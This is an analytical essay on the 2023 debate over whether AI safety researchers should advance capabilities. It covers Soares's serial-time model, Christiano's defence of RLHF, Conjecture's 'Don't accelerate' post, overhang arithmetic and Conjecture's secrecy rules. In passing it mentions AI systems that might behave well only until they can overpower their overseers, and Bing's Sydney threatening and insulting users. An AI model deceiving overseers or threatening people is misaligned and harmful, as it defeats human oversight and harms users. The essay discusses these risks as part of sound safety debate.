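# "Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve": the argument against safety labs doing capabilities work

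## The dispute over capabilities work up to January 2023

Some of the people who build the most advanced AI systems believe these systems could cause a catastrophe, and took up the work partly for that reason. Their critics hold that anyone with this fear should not be making AI more capable. In February 2023, Andrea Miotti and a coauthor at Conjecture, a London startup, made this criticism in a short post, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. By then, the dispute included a concrete question, which was whether safety researchers at OpenAI had made the world safer or brought the danger closer by developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They had been working on this training method since 2017, and the company used it to train ChatGPT, a chatbot it released at the end of November 2022.

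The fear is that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to align it. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems better at tasks in general.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is both alignment and capabilities work. After its first round of training, a language model only predicts how a text will continue, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers then have people rate the model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model by trial and error towards answers that score highly. The adjusted model does what users ask far more often, which makes it aligned in a modest, everyday sense and also a much better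 product. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used in the first round.

When safety research improves capabilities as a side effect, researchers call the gain a capability externality. Deliberate acceleration, by contrast, means advancing capabilities on purpose, on the grounds that this will help safety. The dispute over RLHF was at first about capability externalities but later went beyond them.

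In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle that bears on such cases, "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) shows that the principle is hard to apply. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, partly because it might help with the hazards of nanotechnology. The difficulty is more obvious with RLHF, because the same technique is both protective and dangerous.

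### Soares and the shortage of calendar time

People whose safety research also advances capabilities often defend it by saying that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian alignment nonprofit, rejected this defense in 2022 and used a toy model to explain why.

Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Adding people can't shorten these pieces, because each step in a piece has to wait for the one before it. The four pieces can be done in parallel, so alignment would take at least 25 years.

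If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too little time to finish the long pieces, even if the project also delivers all 900 person-years of the other research.

Soares placed the study of how existing models behave near the parallel end, since many people can make observations at once. He placed work near the serial end if it needs the right concepts before it can start. He compared such work to Einstein's general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thought somebody had to go away and rethink for years. Sometimes, he added, a field has to raise a new generation on half-right concepts before anyone finds better ones.

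Soares also imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to stop at the brink of AGI. The researcher argues that the best minds of the day will then turn to alignment, with a real system to study and plenty of money. Soares answered that this would provide many researcher-years but hardly any calendar years, since he expected a handful at most between the first fledgling AGI and disaster.

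The arithmetic is sound, but the example's numbers fall right at the threshold where losing two years matters. If AGI is 40 years away, the loss does no harm in this model. If AGI is 20 years away, it also does no harm, because the cause was already hopeless. The two years matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. For someone unsure of the date, the speed-up therefore raises the chance of failure by the probability that AGI would have arrived in that window. Soares called the model a simplification, and his actual belief was that serial research is the bottleneck. Some readers disputed this, pointing out that he had taken his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering makes good use of extra people, as the pace of technology in wartime suggests. Defenders replied that alignment had not yet become an engineering problem, because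 nobody knew even in principle what solving it would involve.

Soares approved of some safety research that might also advance capabilities, such as theoretical work on the nature of goal-directed systems, partly because he thought it did more of the alignment work that has to be done in sequence. He objected to people doing capabilities work at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who told themselves that they were also helping alignment, or that alignment would get easier once powerful AI was close. He was fairly confident that a large share of them did more harm than good.

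### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, one of the people criticised, responded in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* on 25 January 2023. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021, and he still stood by his decision to do that work.

Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF predated its commercial success. He thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and to train it towards the ones they judged good. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people are poor judges of complicated consequences and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. Possible remedies included giving the human judges AI assistants, or having AI systems debate each other in front of them. But before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to believed that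 training on expensive human judgments was impractical, and so had no interest in the problems that would come afterwards. Christiano meant RLHF to remove that obstacle.

Christiano claimed that this work had several benefits. Researchers who have built the basic method can observe how it fails instead of only arguing about it, and he thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. He also argued that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients, especially learning from an overseer whose time is scarce. Finally, he argued that a safety community that avoided everything useful would never learn to turn ideas into working systems, a skill it will need whichever alignment method it ends up using.

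The opposing charge was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens the dangerous kind. Christiano's reply relied on the work's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", and that imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. As the commercial value of RLHF grew, he argued, it would become more certain that somebody would build it. He also expected such side effects to be small in general, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

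Christiano's other argument concerned overhang, which is unused potential, in existing models or in available computing power and money, that could later be released quickly. He argued that if labs avoid RLHF, the public will underestimate for longer what AI can do, and progress will slow for a while and then speed up suddenly when people find out. He applied the same reasoning to spending. He would much rather training a world-changing AI system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the lower cost leaves more room for a sudden jump in investment.

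Christiano's argument rested on a belief close to the opposite of Soares's. He expected the great majority of effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems much nearer to being dangerous, because they could then study deception and cheating directly. If he is right, losing a year now does less harm than losing a year later. Even so, he claimed only that overhang cancels most of the benefit of slowing down, not all of it. The argument also assumes that nobody will hold back once the potential becomes apparent. One reader asked whether it wouldn't be better to hold back now and then decide together not to rush later either.

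Christiano granted that if the whole approach of training AI on human judgments can't work, then most of the benefits of RLHF are unreal, and he thought that would be a powerful argument against having done it. But he didn't believe the premise. So part of his apparent disagreement with Soares about timing is about whether this approach can work.

Long after publication, Christiano added a footnote with numbers because readers had interpreted the post so differently. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language-model training put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not the top 10. He estimated the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent over the period, and said it had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but both come from the same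 rough judgment, so their agreement doesn't show that the guess is right. They also cover only his share, not the whole effect of RLHF. Four days is less than a hundredth of the two years in Soares's example, so someone who accepts both the toy model and Christiano's figure should conclude that his work did very little harm.

### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, did not accept anything like that figure. In the comments there under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that ChatGPT alone should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He did not think others were about to do the same. He said no other lab focused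 on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano thought the product mattered more than the training method. OpenAI had built ChatGPT for ordinary users to talk to directly, whereas earlier models sat behind an interface for programmers, and had made it easy for many people to try. Another commenter added that it was free. Christiano thought ChatGPT went viral because hardly anyone had noticed how good language models already were. In his view, people would have noticed anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out, and training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

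The evidence available then could not settle the dispute. OpenAI had two models that seemed naturally comparable: text-davinci-002, trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But the two may also have differed in their training data, and average quality on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, Sydney, began to threaten and insult its users. Habryka, relying on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were commercially useless. Someone else in the thread thought Microsoft had trained it badly, and noted that it repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did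 not.

Habryka and Christiano were closer on how much investment ChatGPT had added than their opening positions suggest. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining it so broadly, and said he would probably be happy to agree that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to a total of that size. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was nearer to 8–16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He worried at least as much about the number of competitors, since regulation would be harder with both Microsoft and Google in the race.

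These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or a month or two by his estimate. That is far more than a few days and far less than two years, and neither man had a way to measure the impact.

Another commenter argued that the safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF, because others would have done it anyway, or are to blame for the acceleration, because others would not have. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, is the main kind of effect anyone has in science and engineering, and that even a real harm has to be weighed against the good. The reply is fair, but it also reduces the credit he can claim, because if RLHF was coming regardless, the safety researchers gained only a head start on the research that follows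 it.

He conceded that the head start had been worth less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on much smaller models, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile done work better suited to small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact.

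Christiano also thought the critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. He wrote that the big argument for harm was that safety-motivated people were helping to train language models at all. Training a large language model is plainly capabilities work, and people who do it for safety are accelerating AI on purpose. A few weeks later, Miotti and his coauthor quoted Christiano on overhang and on his claim that others would have built RLHF anyway, and rejected both as reasons to build it.

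## What the February 2023 post argues

Miotti published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on 15 February 2023, three weeks after Christiano's defence of RLHF. The LessWrong version also credits a user called "remember", while Conjecture's own copy credits only the company. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded Conjecture, a for-profit startup, in late 2021 to do alignment research on a larger scale. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and soon had more than 20 employees. Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaign group.

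The post takes about four minutes to read. Its argument comes to this:

1. Unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe.
2. If so, speeding up public progress towards AGI is bad unless something outweighs the harm.
3. The harm is greater than it looks, even if others would soon have done the same work or the work only uses up an overhang.
4. People have strong incentives to find reasons for capabilities work, and any one group can act on such a reason alone. The case for it must therefore be overwhelming.
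5. The usual arguments that capabilities work helps alignment are plausible at best.
6. So people who accept the first premise should not advance capabilities for the sake of alignment unless they have a much better case than the usual ones.

Miotti and his coauthor use the figure of 10% only to identify the readers they are addressing, and don't defend it. They call speeding up AGI "obviously bad", but this assumes that the years before AGI are fairly safe. One commenter doubted that they are, citing the war in Europe, nuclear proliferation and the spread of bioweapons, and thought AGI might be the better risk to take.

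The word "public" also matters, because progress that stays inside one company does little to help its competitors. Conjecture expected its own researchers to come across ways of making AI more capable, and planned to keep them secret.

### If others would do it anyway

Christiano had defended RLHF partly by arguing that somebody else would soon have built it. Miotti and his coauthor reply that this reasoning treats AI research as an efficient market, where somebody promptly picks up every good idea. But few people worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may go unused for a long time. They allow that RLHF itself was perhaps too easy for everyone to miss, which concedes a good part of Christiano's example.

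*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay by another member of the alignment community, gives the opposite impression of the market. Its author often heard people call an idea too dangerous to share, then found that it had been in the published literature for years, with very mixed results. An apparent gap in the research may be a place where several doctoral students tried something, failed, and could not publish the failure. Both accounts rest on experience rather than data, and both may be right. Most ideas that outsiders think are new and powerful are neither, but the post is about the few that work, and the people most likely to find those are already at the leading labs.

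Miotti and his coauthor also argue that a small gain now can have large effects later. Technical progress often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens once researchers have exhausted an approach. In the post's hypothetical graph, a slight early push brings forward the date of the first "lethal" AGI, and with it the deadline for solving alignment. In the comments, Miotti gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that money grows by 20% a year, it exceeds $12 billion after ten years. Commenters criticized the graph's mathematics, and Miotti said it was only meant to illustrate compounding.

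The post's other reply is that many small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher reasons this way. Suppose that 100 researchers each bring AGI four days closer, which is roughly what Christiano guessed about himself. Each can truthfully say that four days hardly matter, but together they bring AGI more than a year closer. This is a good answer when the "others" who would do the work anyway have the same fears, because they could all hold back. It is much weaker when the others are engineers who don't share those fears, because they would still develop the technique if every alignment researcher abstained.

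### Using up an overhang

Christiano had also argued that it is better to reveal what existing models can do than to let unused potential, or an "overhang", build up and surprise everyone later. Miotti and his coauthor answer that nobody can draw a clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By their account, which Christiano disputed, the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, and labs began training models to use it once it was public.

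Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind whom the post also quotes, wondered why the missing line was an objection. Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang means finding capabilities sooner; he claimed the benefit was that fewer would be left to find later. The case for closing overhangs therefore depends on others finding those capabilities later anyway. If the market for ideas is as inefficient as the post says, some overhangs might remain for years, and closing them now would lose time and gain little.

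The post's second objection is that nobody has a theory that predicts which capabilities are safe in which model. Miotti and his coauthor compare each advance to rolling a die that becomes more loaded against us as capabilities improve. Something harmless in GPT-3 may be dangerous in GPT-4, and a technique that people discover early will go into every later model from the start. GPT-5 might not be enough to cause a catastrophe on its own, they write, but "GPT-5 plus a bunch of other stuff might be." This is a fair reason not to extract everything from current models as fast as possible, but it is less convincing as a reason to think waiting is safe, because nobody can say what would happen if the same capabilities all arrived at once in a stronger model.

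### Why a plausible case is not enough

Miotti and his coauthor want people to treat capabilities work as most people treat stealing, as something that is sometimes necessary but requires a very good excuse. They are especially suspicious of excuses that happen to be profitable. Venture capital, publications, prestige and benchmark records all reward people for making AI more capable, and alignment work offers much less of each. If a hundred people look for reasons to go ahead and five look for reasons to hold back, the hundred will produce more plausible arguments even when holding back is right. The number of such arguments is then weak evidence that any of them is sound.

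Three days later Conjecture published a companion piece, *AGI in sight* (2023), which lists eight arguments against slowing down that its authors had met repeatedly. One is that stronger AI will help with safety research, so it is better to build it first and do the safety work afterwards. Another favours reaching AGI before an authoritarian country does. A third favours letting an accident happen so that policymakers recognise the danger. The authors disclosed their own bias, since they worked at a company that others might see as a competitor.

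The list also includes the argument that a careful organisation should reach AGI before a less careful one. Christiano considered this one of the two main reasons people have for advancing AI for safety's sake, along with making its arrival more gradual. The February 15 post addresses gradualness, which it discusses as overhangs, but its only response to the argument about who reaches AGI first is its general demand for an overwhelming case.

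A second reason for that demand is that one group can advance AI without asking the others. Suppose ten groups are considering a harmful step, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If the step instead needed the approval of a majority, the chance of a mistake would be about 1 in 7,000.

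A higher standard of proof can substitute for the missing vote. If each of the ten groups is strict enough to make the mistake only 1% of the time, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls to a little under 10%, about what it would have been with one group deciding alone at the old standard. Even if this strictness means that each group recognises a good step only half the time, at least one of them will almost certainly take it.

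These figures assume that the groups judge independently, which alignment researchers don't, since they read the same forums and often know one another. If all ten groups would make the same mistake, the chance of a bad step is 10% again, so the true figure for ten groups is between 10% and 65%. The curse is still a reason for a group to be more cautious than if it alone could act. But it doesn't show that the standard should be as high as "overwhelming", which would depend on how many groups there are and how often they err.

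### Side effects and deliberate acceleration

Miotti and his coauthor write that some circumstances may require capabilities work, though they don't describe any. Their test is whether the work will "obviously advance alignment enough to be worth the downsides". In the comments, Christiano suggested that faster progress had been good for the world until about GPT-3. Miotti agreed that there had been such a turning point, but put it at about GPT-2.

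In the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano wrote that capability externalities were a much smaller issue than people deliberately advancing AI to make it safer. Miotti replied that Conjecture also worried about externalities and had a policy for them, but that the post's main concern was deliberate acceleration. He had in mind people who argue for building systems closer to being dangerous sooner because safety research on them is more fruitful.

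The passage the post quotes from Christiano on what others would have done is about "incidental capabilities progress from safety research". Shah pointed out that if others will do the work anyway, this means only that the harm is small, not that anyone has a reason to do it. This argument can excuse an alignment researcher whose method turns out to be useful to industry. But a lab that trains frontier models for the sake of safety also has to show some benefit, and the burden of proof matters most there.

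Christiano and Miotti disagreed about how to apply the argument. Christiano thought OpenAI was probably making things worse. He had "significant unease" about Anthropic's plan and would not have carried it out himself, but after thinking it through he judged its expected impact to be good. Miotti asked how he could hold both views. He thought a plan that speeds up AI and makes even a sympathetic judge uneasy is bad unless somebody proves otherwise. Because Christiano weighed the likely gains and losses while Miotti started with a presumption against the plan, they could agree on every estimate and still reach different verdicts.

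### Conjecture's own record

The policy that Miotti mentioned is Conjecture's set of internal rules on infohazards, published in July 2022. Conjecture used the term to mean information that would bring AGI closer if it spread. The rules divide projects into secret ones, which only people on a written list may know about, private ones, open to particular groups, and public ones. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. If someone asks for secrecy, Leahy, the chief executive and "infohazard coordinator", must justify any refusal. Staff may not even reveal that the company is interested in a published technique for training networks faster. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, loses their job.

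The policy relies on much the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. Publication, by contrast, needs the agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano, among others, as one of those outsiders. The company wrote "shame on us if we break this principle," inviting others to hold it to these rules.

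*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* puts the burden of proof on people who want secrecy. They would need strong evidence that a finding advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper, works at scale, isn't already known and has no bearing on safety. It argues that without outside criticism, people overrate their own ideas and leaders can justify almost anything by appealing to reasons they can't share. It doesn't mention Conjecture, but the objection applies to Conjecture's rules. They could prevent real leaks, but a secret project gets very little outside criticism.

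In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of the company on the Effective Altruism Forum. They considered its secrecy rules among the strictest at any AI company, and stricter than they would have liked. But Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn the rules. Only Leahy could see every project, so employees might not know whether the company was adding to the danger.

Much of their evidence of acceleration concerned Leahy's other work. He had led EleutherAI, a research collective that built language models and released them for free. In February 2022, after Conjecture had been founded, EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters. The group believed it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, though it was far smaller than GPT-3. The critics also held that EleutherAI had been pivotal in creating Stability AI, which raised $100 million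 to train and release large models. They acknowledged that safety researchers had made good use of EleutherAI's models.

The critics' case against Conjecture itself was mostly a forecast. The company planned to build products on its own language models and had released a transcription tool. The critics expected a successful product to draw more investment into the field and rivals with better models to copy it. They thought Conjecture would then have to train frontier models itself or pay a competitor for access. They did not report that Conjecture had advanced the frontier, and thought it had done far less to fuel the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

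Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They said that the pros and cons of releasing small open models had been a nuanced question, and that the critics were wrong about where the race was coming from. They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban. The critics replied that worries about other labs did not remove their worries about Conjecture. The February post had given financial incentives as a main reason to distrust arguments for capabilities work, and that reason is somewhat weaker if the labs act out of conviction, as Conjecture's leaders claimed.

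## The objections of 2023: how much harm does acceleration do?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* called acceleration obviously bad but did not estimate the harm. In the comments, Rohin Shah asked Miotti and his coauthor to write down equations and plug in numbers. He and Christiano then did some of this themselves, and both concluded that the harm was smaller than the post suggested.

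### Compounding

Shah pointed out that the "small increase" in the post's graph is huge, since it brings the deadline forward by a third to a half of the time remaining. To have that effect, a researcher might need a new training method that achieves GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computing power.

His more general objection was that exponential growth gives an early discovery no extra leverage. Let capabilities grow as C(t) = C₀·e^(kt), and suppose a discovery raises them by a fraction g overnight. From then on they follow (1 + g)·C₀·e^(kt), which reaches any given level earlier by

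ln(1 + g) / k

The date of the discovery doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose capabilities double every year, so that k = ln 2, or about 0.693. A 10% jump then brings AGI forward by 0.0953/0.693 = 0.14 years, or about 50 days, whether it happens ten years before AGI or one. The gap in time between the two curves stays at 50 days even though the vertical gap keeps widening, which makes the graph look alarming.

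One commenter thought the post's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, and in one sense it does. Suppose dC/dt = kC², so that growth is faster than exponential, as it might be if AI systems did more and more of the research. Capabilities then go to infinity after 1/(kC₀) years, and a 10% jump in capabilities divides the remaining time by 1.1. This shortens the remaining time by 0.91 years if ten years are left but by only 0.18 if two are left, so the same percentage gain has five times the effect when it comes at the earlier point.

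Even in this example, the loss stays at 0.91 years after the event, because the rest of the field would have needed that long to make the 10% gain without help. Shah's rule measures the harm as the time everyone else would have taken to get equally far. It works for any growth curve on which the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, but fails when a discovery also changes something else, such as how much money is in the field.

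Miotti's example of an extra $2 billion growing at 20% a year is closer to that case. He offered no equations because he thought nobody understands progress well enough for modelling it to be a good use of time. Shah asked why the discovery should attract the same amount of money now as later. If the whole field's budget also grows at 20% a year, a discovery that attracts $2 billion today might attract $12 billion in ten years, and the total in ten years would be the same whether the discovery came now or then. Miotti's argument is stronger for an event that makes the budget grow faster, for instance by starting a race between large companies.

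### What closing an overhang gives back

Christiano claimed that closing an overhang now slows progress later, and he estimated by how much. He guessed that if AI looks a year more advanced today, AGI arrives only about half a year sooner, because progress also depends on larger budgets, better chips and newly trained researchers, which all take time. The world then loses a year now but regains half a year in the period closer to AGI. If time in that later period is worth twice as much for safety, the loss and the gain cancel out.

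More generally, suppose a fraction r of the lost time is regained later, and a later year is worth v times a present one. Acceleration then breaks even when r × v = 1. If alignment needs long unbroken stretches of research, as Soares believes, early years may be worth as much as late ones. In that case v is 1, and if r is one half, half the loss remains. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger, though he put the average difference lower. If v is 10 and r is still one half, the time regained would be worth five times the time lost.

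He judged that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, but thought it fairly likely that he would one day decide it had helped. He added that if dangerous AI was very close, speeding it up could do significant net harm.

His view that acceleration became harmful only around GPT-3 rests on the same reasoning. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the world might have reached the capabilities of 2023 in about 2018, only five years early. Progress after GPT-3 would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easy discoveries and training runs would already have been large. Getting from GPT-3 to the capabilities of 2023 would have taken eight years instead of three, leaving more time for safety research on models of that kind.

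The post's reply to Christiano was that he was treating the path of AI as inevitable. It put the turning point at GPT-2, and argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to scaling up single, general-purpose language models when researchers might instead have pursued symbolic systems or divided problems among many small networks. It considered the path taken one of the worse ones for safety, though it held that a system trained purely by trial and error, without language, would be worse still. If this is right, Christiano's calculation leaves out a harm, since getting half a year back later doesn't undo a commitment to a more dangerous kind of AI.

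The closest thing to data came from a commenter at AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress. In unpublished work, the group had looked at whether a large advance affects the pace of later progress, in AI and in other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect, whereas Christiano's account predicts a slowdown. But the dataset was small, the statistics were rough, and the trends the group had studied were not slowing down anyway. The commenter still thought Christiano was probably right.

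Another commenter listed conditions under which closing an overhang would be clearly good. It must be nearly certain that someone would eventually close it, and closing it early must not speed up later progress, either by prompting earlier investment through an impressive demonstration or by giving people more time to gain insights from the better systems. The overhang also can't be the last obstacle to AGI. In the commenter's ideal case, AGI is exactly X years away, and pressing a button delivers half of the remaining research at once, followed by a pause of X/2 years. AGI still arrives on the original date, but safety researchers have the more advanced systems from the start.

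No real decision meets those conditions. This doesn't refute Christiano, who claimed only that slower progress later would partly offset the acceleration. When challenged, the commenter made the weaker claim that closing an overhang usually does more harm than good. Still, the conditions show why later progress might not slow. ChatGPT revealed what existing models could do, but it also brought in money that could fund further progress.

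The overhang argument was still in dispute three years later. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, cited it as an example of relying too heavily on economic reasoning. Ngo wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the danger of a computing overhang to justify moving quickly until it became more useful to push for more chip production. A reader complained that Ngo had misrepresented Christiano, and Ngo reworded the passage to say that preventing overhangs can "largely offset" the harm of acceleration. The reader thought this was still misleading, because an action that speeds up AI needs some other benefit to do good overall. On that reading, a lab can't justify deliberate acceleration by pointing to overhangs alone.

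### The side effects of safety research

Christiano also estimated the harm from capability externalities, using three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
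- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Each month, safety researchers bring capabilities forward by A × B months. Each month of acceleration does C times as much harm as a month of their safety research does good. The harm is therefore A × B × C times the benefit, or between 1% and 10% of it.

Christiano thought B was the most interesting point of disagreement. Other people in the safety community seemed to put it nearer to 1, and often nearer to 10 for the alignment work they considered good. The answer depends heavily on it:

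| Harm as a share of benefit | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

He wrote that side effects become worth thinking about at B = 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects at B = 10.

A B of 10 would mean that safety researchers advance capabilities ten times as much as they would if they were trying to. This sounds absurd as an average, but a few projects can dominate an average. For example, if 99 projects in 100 have a B of 0.1 and the last has a B of 100, the average is about 1.1. People who blame RLHF for the success of ChatGPT believe it was such a project. The estimate is therefore a good reason not to worry about safety research in general, but it doesn't tell us much about particular projects that look commercially valuable.

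Christiano thought most corrections would lower the figure. He argued that research is less than 30% of what brings AGI closer, once one counts better chips, experience with products and the training of new people, so his own estimate was nearer 1%. He also guessed that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics to avoid side effects, the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less of everything, because they would crowd into the remaining topics. C might be an exception to the downward corrections, since he expected it to rise as the world did more to prepare for AI, because losing a month would then mean losing more preparation.

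He suspected that many critics really believed the safety research in question didn't make anyone safer. If so, he wrote, they should say that, because the work would be a waste even without side effects.

The estimate does not cover deliberate acceleration. A person who works directly on capabilities has a B of 1 by definition, and produces no ordinary safety research in the same month to offset the harm. Christiano thought the post also overstated the case against such work.

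### Whether alignment researchers feel the pull

Shah doubted that alignment researchers have the incentives the post described, which didn't match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety research. He also doubted that these researchers hear more arguments for capabilities work than for caution. The arguments for acceleration addressed to them were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment by Shah himself and one other short post, while advocates of slowing down had a long, well-known essay and a category of posts on LessWrong. Shah later remembered two more arguments for speed, that world politics might get worse and that AGI might help with other dangers, but they didn't change his mind.

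One of the post's authors replied that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too. They care about status, many of them work for companies that build advanced AI, and the economy rewards new capabilities. Shah agreed that peers influence people a great deal, but he thought alignment researchers listened mostly to one another. His evidence was that they had come to expect a serious chance of catastrophe from AI while most of the world thought the idea was silly.

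A commenter who had joined OpenAI felt drawn to capabilities work because it was easier to fund and more prestigious, and also needed a lot of willpower to resist wanting to believe that the danger was small. Someone replied that many alignment researchers would recognise different motives in themselves, such as discomfort at contributing to a possible catastrophe and pressure from friends to work on safety.

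These personal reports can all be true, because the incentives depend on where a person works. The incentives are probably strongest inside a company that sells AI models, which is also where people are most likely to accelerate AI on purpose. For researchers elsewhere, the post's reasoning can weaken its own case for caution. If an oversupply of arguments is a reason to discount them, a community that mostly produces arguments for caution should discount those.

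### Chain-of-thought prompting and the models that followed

"Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve" claimed that the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting beyond AI Dungeon had "drastically" slowed progress. Shah asked how the authors knew this. Christiano doubted nearly all of it. He thought that the method was an obvious thing to try on mathematics problems, that people inside the labs had discussed it many times, and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. He thought the delay had almost no effect on when AGI would arrive. The authors replied that several sources had told them the AI Dungeon story, that Google had used the method in training PaLM, then its most powerful model, and that more impressive models attract investment.

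An early LessWrong post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, supports part of each account. Its author used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to break the task of adding up a list into steps, then ran separate copies of the model on the parts. So people were doing something like this early on, but the post was public and the method was fragile. The model struggled with larger sums, the author almost gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked, and a reader who tried the method got increasingly confused answers.

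In 2023 Christiano also asked what significant gain had come from training models to reason in steps, since he believed ChatGPT didn't use it. A large gain came later, starting in September 2024 when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1, and showed others how to build such a model. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, a 2025 retrospective, most new language models now routinely reason, and the change immediately improved their mathematics and programming. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, treats reasoning as a second way to scale AI, since developers can spend more computing power on each answer as well as on training.

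Noam Brown, who made those slides, helped to develop o1 at OpenAI. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he said that a model must already be fairly capable to benefit from extra thinking, and that the approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. A pigeon, he said, won't get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. This agrees with Christiano's explanation of why the approach spread when it did.

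But Brown also thought that reasoning models could have come earlier. He had expected them to take a long time, until Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the problem might not be so hard. He also said that a colleague had left for a rival lab after OpenAI made the discovery but before it announced o1. The colleague hadn't thought the discovery very important, but when OpenAI announced o1, the rival's researchers saw at once that it was and changed their whole research agenda. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* similarly reports that researchers had long suspected reinforcement learning would work on language models, but it was unclear whether it would work on complex tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

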